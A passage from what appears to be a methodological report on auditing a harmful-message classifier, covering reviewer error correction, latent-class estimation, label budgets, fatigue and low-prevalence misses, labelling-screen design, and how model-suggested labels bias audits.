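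The correction also needs accurate error rates for the reviewers. If the auditor assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% but the real rate is 1.1%, the corrected estimate is about 2,000 misses. If the real rate is 0.9%, the estimate is about ten, and the filter looks almost perfect. To estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would need the reviewers' labels on about 38,000 messages already confirmed harmless by a more accurate standard. An auditor who could apply that standard to so many messages could probably use it for the audit itself.

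In this example, it is much cheaper to have an expert reread the 55 unflagged messages that reviewers called harmful. This removes most of the false alarms, but it can only raise the measured sensitivity, so the expert should also reread a random sample of the messages that reviewers called harmless. The same correction applies when a judge model does the labelling, and it requires the judge's error rates.

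### Estimating reviewers' errors without an answer key

When several reviewers label the same items, their disagreements partly show how often they are wrong. In a two-class task, exactly one of two disagreeing reviewers is wrong, so two reviewers who disagree on 12% of items have an average error rate of at least 6%. This holds without any assumptions, but it is only a minimum.

Latent-class methods estimate each reviewer's error rates together with the unknown true labels. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method in 1979, and Chew and colleagues describe it as separating each reviewer's systematic bias from random error. The calculation typically starts by provisionally treating the majority vote on each item as the true label and working out how often each reviewer departs from it. It then recalculates each item's probable true label, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem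 more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

For two classes, three reviewers are just enough to estimate the prevalence and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Those are seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight possible answer patterns provide seven independent numbers. Two reviewers provide only three numbers for five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter solved this problem by using two populations with different prevalence. Each population provides three numbers, which makes six, and there are also six unknowns if the reviewers have the same error rates in both populations.

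Latent-class methods assume that reviewers make mistakes independently once the true class is fixed. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and every reviewer labels those correctly but wrongly calls the same 1% of harmless messages harmful. Their labels would be identical to those of flawless reviewers working on a pool where 1.99% of messages are harmful. The labels alone can't distinguish the two cases, and a latent-class method would conclude that the reviewers made no mistakes. Later versions, such as GLAD, also estimate how difficult each item is. This helps when difficult items produce disagreement, but it can't identify an item that every reviewer mislabels.

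### Classifiers that are better than their reviewers

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) argues that reviewers can sometimes certify a classifier that is more accurate than they are. It also argues that people are mistaken when they treat the agreement between reviewers as the highest accuracy a classifier can reach, as they sometimes do.

Their argument first limits how good the reviewers can be. Two reviewers agree at least as often as they are both right. If one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. The square of the average accuracy therefore can't exceed the average agreement, where the average includes each reviewer's perfect agreement with themselves:

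average reviewer accuracy ≤ √(average agreement).

The classifier's agreement with the pooled human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy if, where the pooled label is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the wrong one. In a two-class task, this means that s, the share of wrong labels the classifier repeats, is at most one half. If this lower bound is above the upper bound on the reviewers' average accuracy, the classifier is more accurate than the average reviewer.

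Xu and colleagues applied this to two well-known language tests. On SST-2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, the average reviewer's accuracy was at most about 94% and the best model scored 97.1%. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the average reviewer's accuracy was at most 87.9% and the best model scored 91.9%. Xu and colleagues report 99.99% confidence that the SNLI model is better than the average reviewer, but only 62% for the SST-2 model, which had a much smaller test set.

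The SNLI result is less secure than it looks because the limit of 87.9% leaves out each reviewer's agreement with themselves. The paper justifies this only as an approximation for large numbers of reviewers, but SNLI has five per item. The limit the paper proves is 90.4%, and using it in the same formula lowers the confidence to roughly 70%.

The assumption about shared errors is a bigger worry. Xu and colleagues tested it on images where people had to pick the most common colour or shape, and it held comfortably. But they trained those models on computer-generated images with known answers, so the models could not have learned the reviewers' mistakes. The SST-2 and SNLI models learned from the same kind of human labels as those in the test. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some trustworthy labels where possible to check the assumptions, which seems essential for a certificate.

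A classifier that beats the average reviewer may still be no better than an expert or a majority vote of the same reviewers. The theory also covers only accuracy, which is a poor measure of a filter for rare messages.

### More reviewers or more items

An auditor with a fixed budget can have more people label each item or have them label more items. If each reviewer is wrong independently with probability e, the majority of three is wrong with probability

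3e²(1 − e) + e³.

An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8% with three reviewers and 0.9% with five. The auditor can get the three-reviewer result with fewer labels by using the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, which takes 2.18 labels per item on average.

Voting removes much less error when the mistakes are concentrated on certain items. Suppose each reviewer mislabels 10% of items, 8% because those items fool everyone and 2% at random. A majority vote of three reviewers lowers the error rate only to 8.1%, and adding more reviewers barely reduces it further. Voting also amplifies any mistake that most people make. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of missing a particular harmful message, a majority of three will miss it 65% of the time. In one laboratory experiment on rare cases, majority voting increased misses.

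Still, voting can be well worth the money where errors are independent. An example is a classifier with 95% true accuracy, audited by reviewers with a 10% error rate on a budget of 3,000 labels.

| Reviewers per item | Items | Expected measured accuracy | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 86.0% | 84.8% to 87.2% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 92.5% | 90.8% to 94.1% |
| 5 | 600 | 94.2% | 92.4% to 96.1% |

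Only the smallest and most carefully labelled set has an interval that contains the true value. If the auditor knew that the reviewers' error rate was 10%, a single label per item would be better, because the corrected result would have a margin of about 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for five reviewers. The extra reviewers mainly help when that rate is unknown.

Dorner and Hardt reach the opposite conclusion for a different task, finding the better of two classifiers. They prove that with a large enough budget, it is best to collect one label per item. Intuitively, using three reviewers per item increases the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5, while cutting the number of items to a third increases the random error by a factor of about 1.73. A numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings also found that one label was consistently best. But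 Dorner and Hardt make an exception when the precise error rate matters more than the ranking, as it does for a certificate.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that collecting one human rating per document gave more stable rankings than collecting two ratings each for half as many documents.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology ran a broader set of simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They fitted statistical models to real collections of human ratings and used the models to generate artificial ratings. They then created two artificial classifiers, one slightly worse than the other, and looked for the smallest number of labels that would show a significant difference between the two. They repeated this with 1 to 500 reviewers per item. The table shows the results for accuracy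 and for total variation, which measures how far the classifier's distribution of answers is from the reviewers'.

| Ratings the simulation imitates | Accuracy: labels needed | Accuracy: reviewers per item | Total variation: labels needed | Total variation: reviewers per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
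| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two reviewers per item were best in four of the five cases. In another run based on the toxic comments, with 2,500 labels in total, the better classifier had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one reviewer, 65% with ten and 41% with 100.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for practitioners, says that the usual one to five raters per item are often not enough and that about 1,000 labels can give reproducible results. This advice applies to measures of the whole range of opinion. For accuracy, the same summary recommends more items. The small budgets also cover very few items. A thousand labels with 120 reviewers per item cover about eight comments, and 250 labels with 240 reviewers per item cover one tweet. Samples this small may be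 enough to separate two artificial classifiers in a simulation, but no auditor could claim that eight comments represent a million messages.

Pandita and colleagues say they have not validated the results on newly collected data, because their laboratory could not afford to. The recommended numbers also depend on how the simulation treats reviewers. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a different method of resampling the ratings cut the number of reviewers needed per item from 100 to 40 for two measures of this kind.

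Even when the aim is to learn what a panel of reviewers thinks, it can be better to label more items than to collect more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 budget settings tested, significantly in 14. In its three collections of labels, the first extra reviewer's answer improved predictions about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second's. The paper warns that this is not a universal rule.

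When certifying a classifier, a sensible compromise is to have two people label a random part of the audit set before deciding how to label the rest. If they often disagree, either their error rate is too high to ignore or the definition is unclear. High agreement is less informative, because both people may make the same mistakes.

### Items with no single right label

Raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, treat the truth about a subjective item as a distribution of answers. If 60% of people find a message offensive and 40% do not, the truth about that message is the 60/40 split. They conclude that for many common measures even five to ten ratings per item are too few.

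Five people give only a rough idea of how a population splits over a label, and they often get the majority view wrong. When 60% of the population would call a message offensive, a panel of three has a majority for "offensive" about 65% of the time, a panel of five about 68%, and a panel of 25 about 85%. Messages that divide people also limit the score a classifier can get. If a tenth of all messages split people 60 to 40 and everyone agrees on the rest, even a classifier that always gives the majority view will match a single reviewer's label only 96% of the time.

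Before choosing a measure, an auditor has to know whether reviewers disagree because the items are hard or because the reviewers hold different views. Chew and colleagues propose finding out by estimating how much of the variation in labels comes from the item, the reviewer and the occasion.

Chew and colleagues examined whether label errors depend more on the item or the reviewer, using VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs that four people labelled with written reasons. Two months later, the same people judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors depended more on the item than on the reviewer, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. Part of that difference is circular, because they had used the labels themselves to identify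 the ambiguous items. When they counted a label as an error only if its own author later rejected it, nearly all the variation was between reviewers.

They conclude that a truth that differs from person to person fits the task better than a single shared truth. The evidence seems mixed. By their test, personal truths should produce differences between labellers, and between pairs of labeller and judge, that are much larger than the differences between items. In VariErr the variances were 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. How strictly each person judged the labels varied more, at 1.16, but with only four people, one unusually strict judge could account for much of that.

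If the items are the main problem, the auditor can rewrite the definition and the instructions. If people really hold different views, the auditor can report how closely the classifier matches the spread of opinion, or certify it against the majority view of a population. The certificate then has to name that population, because the same classifier might match the majority in one country and not in another.

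## Laboratory and field experiments on reviewer fatigue and rare cases

The formulas for wrong labels treat a reviewer's error rates as fixed, but these rates can change with the conditions of the work. Psychologists have paid particular attention to how long the reviewer has been working and how rare the positives are. Long sessions and rare positives can both make reviewers miss harmful messages, so people often confuse the two effects. They need different remedies, because a break may help a tired reviewer but doesn't make harmful messages more common.

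### Time on task

In the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines 30 to 45 minutes into a shift. The psychologist Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement. It led to rules on breaks, such as a break every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening.

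Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, mention 608 studies of the subject but count only four earlier studies of people doing real work, none of which involved reading text. The first was the wartime radar report. The second, of 16 air traffic radar operators, found no decline in performance. In the third, baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes, taking breaks when they chose, found as many simulated weapons and explosives as those who worked for 20 minutes. The fourth was a Norwegian study of breast screening.

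English breast screening, where two people read every woman's mammograms, provided a larger test. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, randomised 37,688 batches of mammograms from about 1.2 million women. The two readers worked through half the batches in the same order and the other half in opposite orders. If readers tire, opposite orders should catch more cancers, because one reader is still fresh for the cases that the other reaches late. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and they disagreed about equally often in both groups. But the median batch had only 35 women, so the trial was a weak test of long sessions.

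The 2024 analysis used data from the same trial to follow 360 readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. It also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a clear result. The share of cancers the readers caught did not fall significantly. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, because they raised fewer false alarms. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

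This null result does not rule out a modest decline. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five cases, or about 8% over 200 cases. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise.

The Norwegian records show a decline of roughly this size. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% at the tenth case in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. Nobody had randomised the order of the cases, and the records show a missed cancer only if the other radiologist caught it. Backmann and colleagues also suggest that a long run of healthy cases may lower a radiologist's expectation of finding cancer, in which case the rarity of positives, rather than fatigue, would explain part of the decline.

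These radiologists' decline may have been so small because they could slow down or stop when they wanted to, whereas Mackworth's clock kept moving. Most people who label an audit set can also work at their own pace.

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, can also maintain the quality of their work over time. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied about nine million image annotations. In one task, workers judged whether another person's question and answer about an image were correct. Workers who completed at least 100 rounds agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end. The start and end could be weeks apart, so these averages could hide a decline within an afternoon. Agreement with the majority also wouldn't reveal mistakes that most workers shared.

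Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,134 workers, randomly varying the quality required for work to be accepted. A higher standard did not make workers more accurate, but those who fell below it tended to leave. A worker's average on the first five tasks predicted their final accuracy with a mean error of 3.4 points. Choosing reviewers with a short test may therefore help an audit more than limiting their hours.

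Subtle material may be more tiring. Labellers for *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 labelled memes, had to take a break of 10 to 15 minutes after every 45 to 50 minutes of work. They also had a soft cap of 40 to 50 memes per session, because they said sarcasm and offensiveness became harder to judge beyond that. This evidence of fatigue is self-reported, and nobody measured whether the labellers made more errors as they tired.

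### Why people miss rare cases

The evidence on rare positives is much stronger. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes the best-known experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

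Kunar gives two reasons for it. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and they also want more evidence before they say that a target is present. Signal detection theory describes the second of these. Suppose every item gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. For harmless items the strengths follow a bell curve centred on 0, and for harmful items they follow the same curve centred on d′. The reviewer says "harmful" if the impression is stronger than a threshold t. Then

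miss rate = Φ(t − d′), and false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The distance d′ measures how well the reviewer can tell the two classes apart. Psychologists call it "sensitivity", but it is different from the share of positives caught. Raising t increases misses and reduces false alarms without any change in the reviewer's ability.

The threshold that produces the fewest errors in total depends on the prevalence p:

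t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′.

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives:

| Prevalence | Threshold with the fewest errors | Positives missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

If 1% of the messages in an audit set were harmful, a reviewer who aimed only to get as many labels right as possible would miss nine in ten of the harmful ones.

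Professionals also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

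The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be chance. If only the threshold had moved, the model above would predict a miss rate of about 17% in the clinic, but the observed rate was 30%. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, or the gap may be due to the small number of cases. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed to be real. The researchers could not raise prevalence to 50% in the clinic without the radiologists noticing.

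### Feedback can make it worse

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's thresholds shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

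The true average is probably smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because those comparisons lacked enough reported data.

They also found that telling people after each answer whether they were right increased the shift by about one standard deviation. At low prevalence, most of this feedback confirms that the target was absent, which teaches people to expect no target. Feedback summarised after a block of answers had no clear effect, but all the evidence on it came from one publication.

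Without feedback, the effect can disappear or reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who classified items one at a time began to include borderline items in a class as it became rarer, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. For the message filter, this change could do more damage than missed harmful messages, because reviewers who wrongly call even 1% of harmless messages harmful reduce the filter's measured sensitivity from 90% to 46%.

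### Adding known positives

If people miss targets because they expect few of them, adding extra targets should help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 real trials. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 "probe" trials that always contained a T, and showed students where it was after they answered. With probes, students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, probes raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

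However, when all the probes contained one target, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at items that resembled the more frequent probe target but did not inspect more items overall. Another experiment indicated that the probes worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone was not enough.

Raising prevalence worked less well in Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). They compared two independent readers per image with a single reader who saw many extra targets, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44% for the same workload. The single readers tended to find more real targets but also to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling targets from lookalikes. The targets in this study were faint, whereas Becker's Ts were easy to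 recognise once found, so false alarms were unlikely. Chen and Howe's result may be the better guide for ambiguous messages.

Other remedies have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list enforced delays, showing half the display at a time, and telling people which parts of the image they had not looked at. The evidence on having two people search is mixed.

Airports already use something like probes, with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. An auditor could similarly mix known harmful messages into the audit set and leave them out of the final count. These probes would also show how often reviewers miss harmful messages. But the auditor's known examples are probably mostly of kinds the filter already catches, and Becker's results suggest that such probes would do little to help reviewers spot the unfamiliar kinds it misses.

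### When a majority vote makes it worse

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied what happens when several people label each item. The labellers decided whether a pictured white blood cell was a cancerous "blast" cell. The study began with older data from students. The experimenters had told these students what share of each block was blasts but gave them no feedback after practice, so knowing the prevalence may be enough to produce the effect.

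When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Epping and colleagues then drew one, three, five or seven students' answers at random for each picture and took the majority vote. Misses increased with the number of votes. Voting amplifies a mistake that more than half of people make, but only slightly when the share is close to half. If seven students each had an independent 51.1% chance of missing any given blast, their majority vote would miss about 52.4% of blasts. At 25% prevalence, where students did better, voting reduced misses as usual.

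Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the pictures each person saw had known answers, and the app gave feedback on those. The researchers randomly varied whether 20% or 50% of these feedback pictures were blasts, and whether people answered yes or no, or gave a probability. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled pictures in every condition.

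When the feedback was balanced, with 50% blasts, both individuals and groups of nine missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms. People who saw more blasts in the feedback came to expect more among the other pictures.

Asking for probabilities made little difference to individuals' performance. But when blasts made up 20% of the feedback, averaging nine people's probabilities produced far fewer misses than counting nine yes-or-no votes. An average retains the difference between a confident "no" and a hesitant one.

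The largest gain came from recalibration, which adjusts probabilities using items with known answers. For a stated probability p, the adjusted probability f satisfies

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

where α stretches or compresses the answers and β moves them all up or down. With α = 2 and β = 2, for example, a stated 35% becomes 68%, while 10% becomes about 8%. Epping and colleagues chose α and β to fit the feedback pictures. They did this first for each person and then again for the averages of nine people. These are the results when 20% of the feedback pictures were blasts:

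| Labels | Blasts missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no recalibration | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no, majority vote | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then averaged | about 55% | below 3% |
| The same averages, recalibrated again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each person's estimates separately probably made things worse because someone who is unsure should rarely go above 50% when only 20% of cells are blasts. Suppose nine people look at a cell and each correctly estimates a 40% chance that it is a blast. That is twice the starting rate, so if their evidence were independent, the cell would almost certainly be a blast. But the average is still 40%, so the group labels it "not a blast". Among pictures with averages between about 29% and 43%, roughly 75% were blasts. Recalibrating the averages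 corrects this underestimate.

The fall from 28% to 9% therefore combines the effects of probability answers, individual recalibration and group recalibration. Epping and colleagues did not report recalibrating the group averages alone, or calling a cell a blast when three or four of the nine people said yes. Either method would be simpler and might achieve much of the gain.

Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the labels. Those trained on the yes-or-no votes missed 24% of blasts, nearly as many as the votes themselves. An auditor who used the same labelling process to test such a classifier could easily overlook the blasts it had learned to miss.

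Even the best of these error rates would be far too high for the message filter. If reviewers missed 9% of harmful messages and wrongly labelled 3% of harmless ones as harmful, the filter's measured sensitivity would be about 22% instead of 90%. An expert would still have to recheck the messages that reviewers labelled harmful but the filter had not flagged.

### From cells and X-rays to messages and transcripts

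The pictures in these experiments differ from text in ways that could change the size of the effect and even its direction. Reviewers classify a cell picture as a single object, much as they would a short message. They have to search a mammogram, as they would a long transcript with one harmful line. Reviewers of transcripts could therefore both stop reading too soon and demand too much evidence, while reviewers of short messages have less to search.

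Text categories are also defined more loosely. No test can settle whether a joke is a threat in the way a biopsy can settle whether a mammogram showed cancer, so reviewers have more room to widen the class when clear cases are rare. Epping and colleagues say that the bias may differ in strength and form in content moderation. It is safest to assume that rarity will shift reviewers' thresholds for text too, but in a direction the auditor can't know in advance.

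How the auditor arranges the work also changes the prevalence that reviewers see. Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged messages from the filter and keeps them in separate piles. About 48% of the flagged pile and 0.1% of the unflagged pile would be harmful, so reviewers might demand more evidence before calling a message harmful in the unflagged pile, which contains the filter's misses. If they missed 12% of harmful messages in the flagged pile and 30% in the unflagged pile, as the radiologists did at high and low prevalence, the estimated number of filter misses would fall from 1,000 to 700 on average, and the filter's measured sensitivity would rise to 92%. Shuffling the piles together adds no cost, gives every reviewer a prevalence of about 8%, and keeps reviewers from knowing which messages the filter flagged.

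An auditor can measure how rarity affects reviewers' miss rate on a particular kind of text by copying the design of Evans and colleagues, placing known harmful messages in batches where harm is common and in batches where it is rare. To distinguish a 12% miss rate from a 30% one with 80% power, each arm needs about 76 known harmful messages if the two arms use different messages. At 1% prevalence, the rare arm would then contain about 7,600 messages, over half as many as the 13,900 in the random audit.

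## Survey research on how wording, order and suggested answers change labels

Survey methodologists study how a questionnaire's design changes people's answers. Some treat a label as a survey answer, since a reviewer also reads a question, thinks about it and picks an option on a screen. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should therefore expect the same errors that survey researchers have documented for decades.

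In their account, a respondent has to understand the question, recall what is relevant, form a judgement and fit it to one of the options. A reviewer can go wrong at each step. When asked whether a message is a threat, they may understand "threat" more narrowly than the person who wrote the definition, forget an exception in the instructions, or find that no option fits.

Answering carefully is tiring, so many people settle for an answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Respondents often skip instructions and don't click on definitions, especially when they think they already know what a word means. Most people think they know what "harmful" means, so they may label by their own idea of harm instead of the audit's definition. Eckman and colleagues recommend putting definitions in the question itself and writing at an eighth-grade reading level.

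Reviewers also skip parts of the items. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded which words people read while they chose the better of two chatbot responses. On average they read 55% of each response, and they skipped more words in the one they rejected, mostly near the end. Skipping the end is reasonable when a bad opening settles the choice, but an auditor who does so could miss harmful content there.

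Some survey respondents knowingly answer "no" when the truth is "yes", because they have learned that every "yes" leads to follow-up questions. Labelling screens often create the same incentive by asking for a category or severity only when the reviewer chooses "harmful". Because "harmless" is quicker, reviewers have a reason to mislabel harmful messages, which they already tend to miss when such messages are rare or sessions are long. An auditor can remove the incentive by making both answers take the same time, or by having other people fill in the details later.

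### Five versions of one labelling screen

Small differences in wording can change survey answers. People respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them, although forbidding something seems the same as not allowing it.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a labelling screen affects the labels when the definitions stay the same. They randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five versions of a screen for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All read the same tutorial. Three workers labelled each of 3,000 tweets in each version, which produced 44,900 usable sets of labels.

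| Version | What reviewers did | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ticked all labels that applied, on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | For each tweet, judged hate speech, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | For each tweet, judged offensive language, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Judged all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
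| E | Judged all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The difference between 26.8% and 33.5% is large enough to change the result of an audit. Suppose a classifier flags exactly the tweets that version A's reviewers call hateful, and version D's reviewers call those tweets and some others hateful, for a total of 33.5%. The classifier's sensitivity would be 100% by version A's labels and 80% by version D's.

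Version A, which showed the hate speech and offensive language options together, produced the lowest rates for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Its reviewers may have ticked one box and moved on. Seeing the options together may also have led them to focus on the difference between the two.

Eckman and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that separate screens improve labels, but it doesn't show that the extra labels were right. Separate yes-or-no questions make people consider each label, but people also tend to say "yes" to such questions regardless of content. The tweets had no agreed correct labels to check against, and Kern and colleagues say that no version was clearly best.

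The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary messages, because Kern and colleagues deliberately included many difficult tweets. Earlier labellers had disagreed about nearly two-thirds of the sample.

They then trained a small language model, BERT, on the labels from each version and tested each trained model on unseen tweets, using the labels from all five. Some versions' labels gave higher or lower scores whichever version a model was trained on, and models did not score best on labels from their own version. Models for offensive language scored below average on version A's labels, while models for hate speech scored highest on them. The same screen could therefore make one classifier look worse and another look better.

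Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts when collecting labels. An auditor could randomly assign reviewers to two layouts and calculate the result separately for each. If the classifier passes with one layout and fails with the other, the outcome depends on the layout.

### The order of items

Reviewers in version D judged offensive language on a second pass through all their tweets, and they found less of it than the reviewers who judged it first. Kern and colleagues think tiredness or boredom may be the reason, but they did not test this.

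The order of the tweets also seems to matter. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck et al., 2024) reported that reviewers were less likely to flag tweets that came later in the session. Eckman and colleagues point out that the study's design could not show why. The reviewers might have tired, become more discerning with practice, or judged later tweets against worse ones they had already seen (a contrast effect).

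A labeller for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and tending to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This resembles a contrast effect, though it is only one person's impression. Other researchers have found order effects in ratings of emotional intensity and of the sentiment in product reviews.

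The usual remedy is to give each reviewer a different random order. This stops one sequence from pushing all the reviewers' labels on an item in the same direction, though it doesn't remove the effect. It also lets the auditor check for a trend, because the first and second halves of the sessions should contain about the same share of harmful messages. If reviewers flag clearly fewer in the second half, something other than the messages has changed.

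Sorting audit items by the classifier's score would be a bad choice because it could make the classifier's measured sensitivity too high. If the highest scores come first and reviewers flag less as they go on, they will be least likely to recognise harm in the low-scoring messages, which include the harmful ones the classifier missed.

### Labels suggested by a model

Many labelling projects now show reviewers a model's suggested labels and ask them to correct any mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice with 410 crowd workers. The workers labelled excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic, by choosing from a list of themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

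A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. One more group saw labels from Meta's open model Llama 3.1.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save time in the study by Schroeder and colleagues, who had expected that they would. The control group took 54 seconds per excerpt and the groups with suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, although they may have spent some of the extra time on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Eckman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which suggestions did speed up labelling, so the effect may depend on the task. Participants in the Schroeder study who saw suggestions also felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

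The majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen when no suggestions were shown, and 81% to 87% when they were, whether or not the screen said that the labels came from AI. The control group applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against both sets of human labels using F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision and sensitivity.

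| Model | Scored against unaided labels | Scored against labels from people who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models gave exactly the same answers in both columns. Only the reference labels had moved.

Some suggestions may have corrected real mistakes by the crowd workers. The themes are open to interpretation, and the unaided workers often disagreed with each other. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that experts may be harder to sway. But even if the assisted labels were better, they could not show how good the model was, because the model had helped produce them.

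### Why this makes an audit circular

An audit is informative only if the reviewers would have noticed the classifier's mistakes. Suppose they recognise every mistake when they work alone, but accept a share r of the mistakes when they see the classifier's answer. If the true error rate is p, the measured error rate is

measured error rate = (1 − r) · p.

If reviewers accept every answer, r is 1 and the classifier looks perfect whatever its true error rate.

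If a classifier has a true error rate of 1.5% and reviewers who see its answers accept two-thirds of its mistakes, the measured error rate is 0.5%. The classifier would then have an 82% chance of passing an audit of about 1,940 items designed to certify an error rate below 1%. If the reviewers couldn't see its answers, its chance of passing would be less than 0.1%.

Agreement between reviewers does not reveal this effect, because people who see the same suggestion all move towards it and so agree more often. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five reviewers accepted was 8% in the control group and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on screen.

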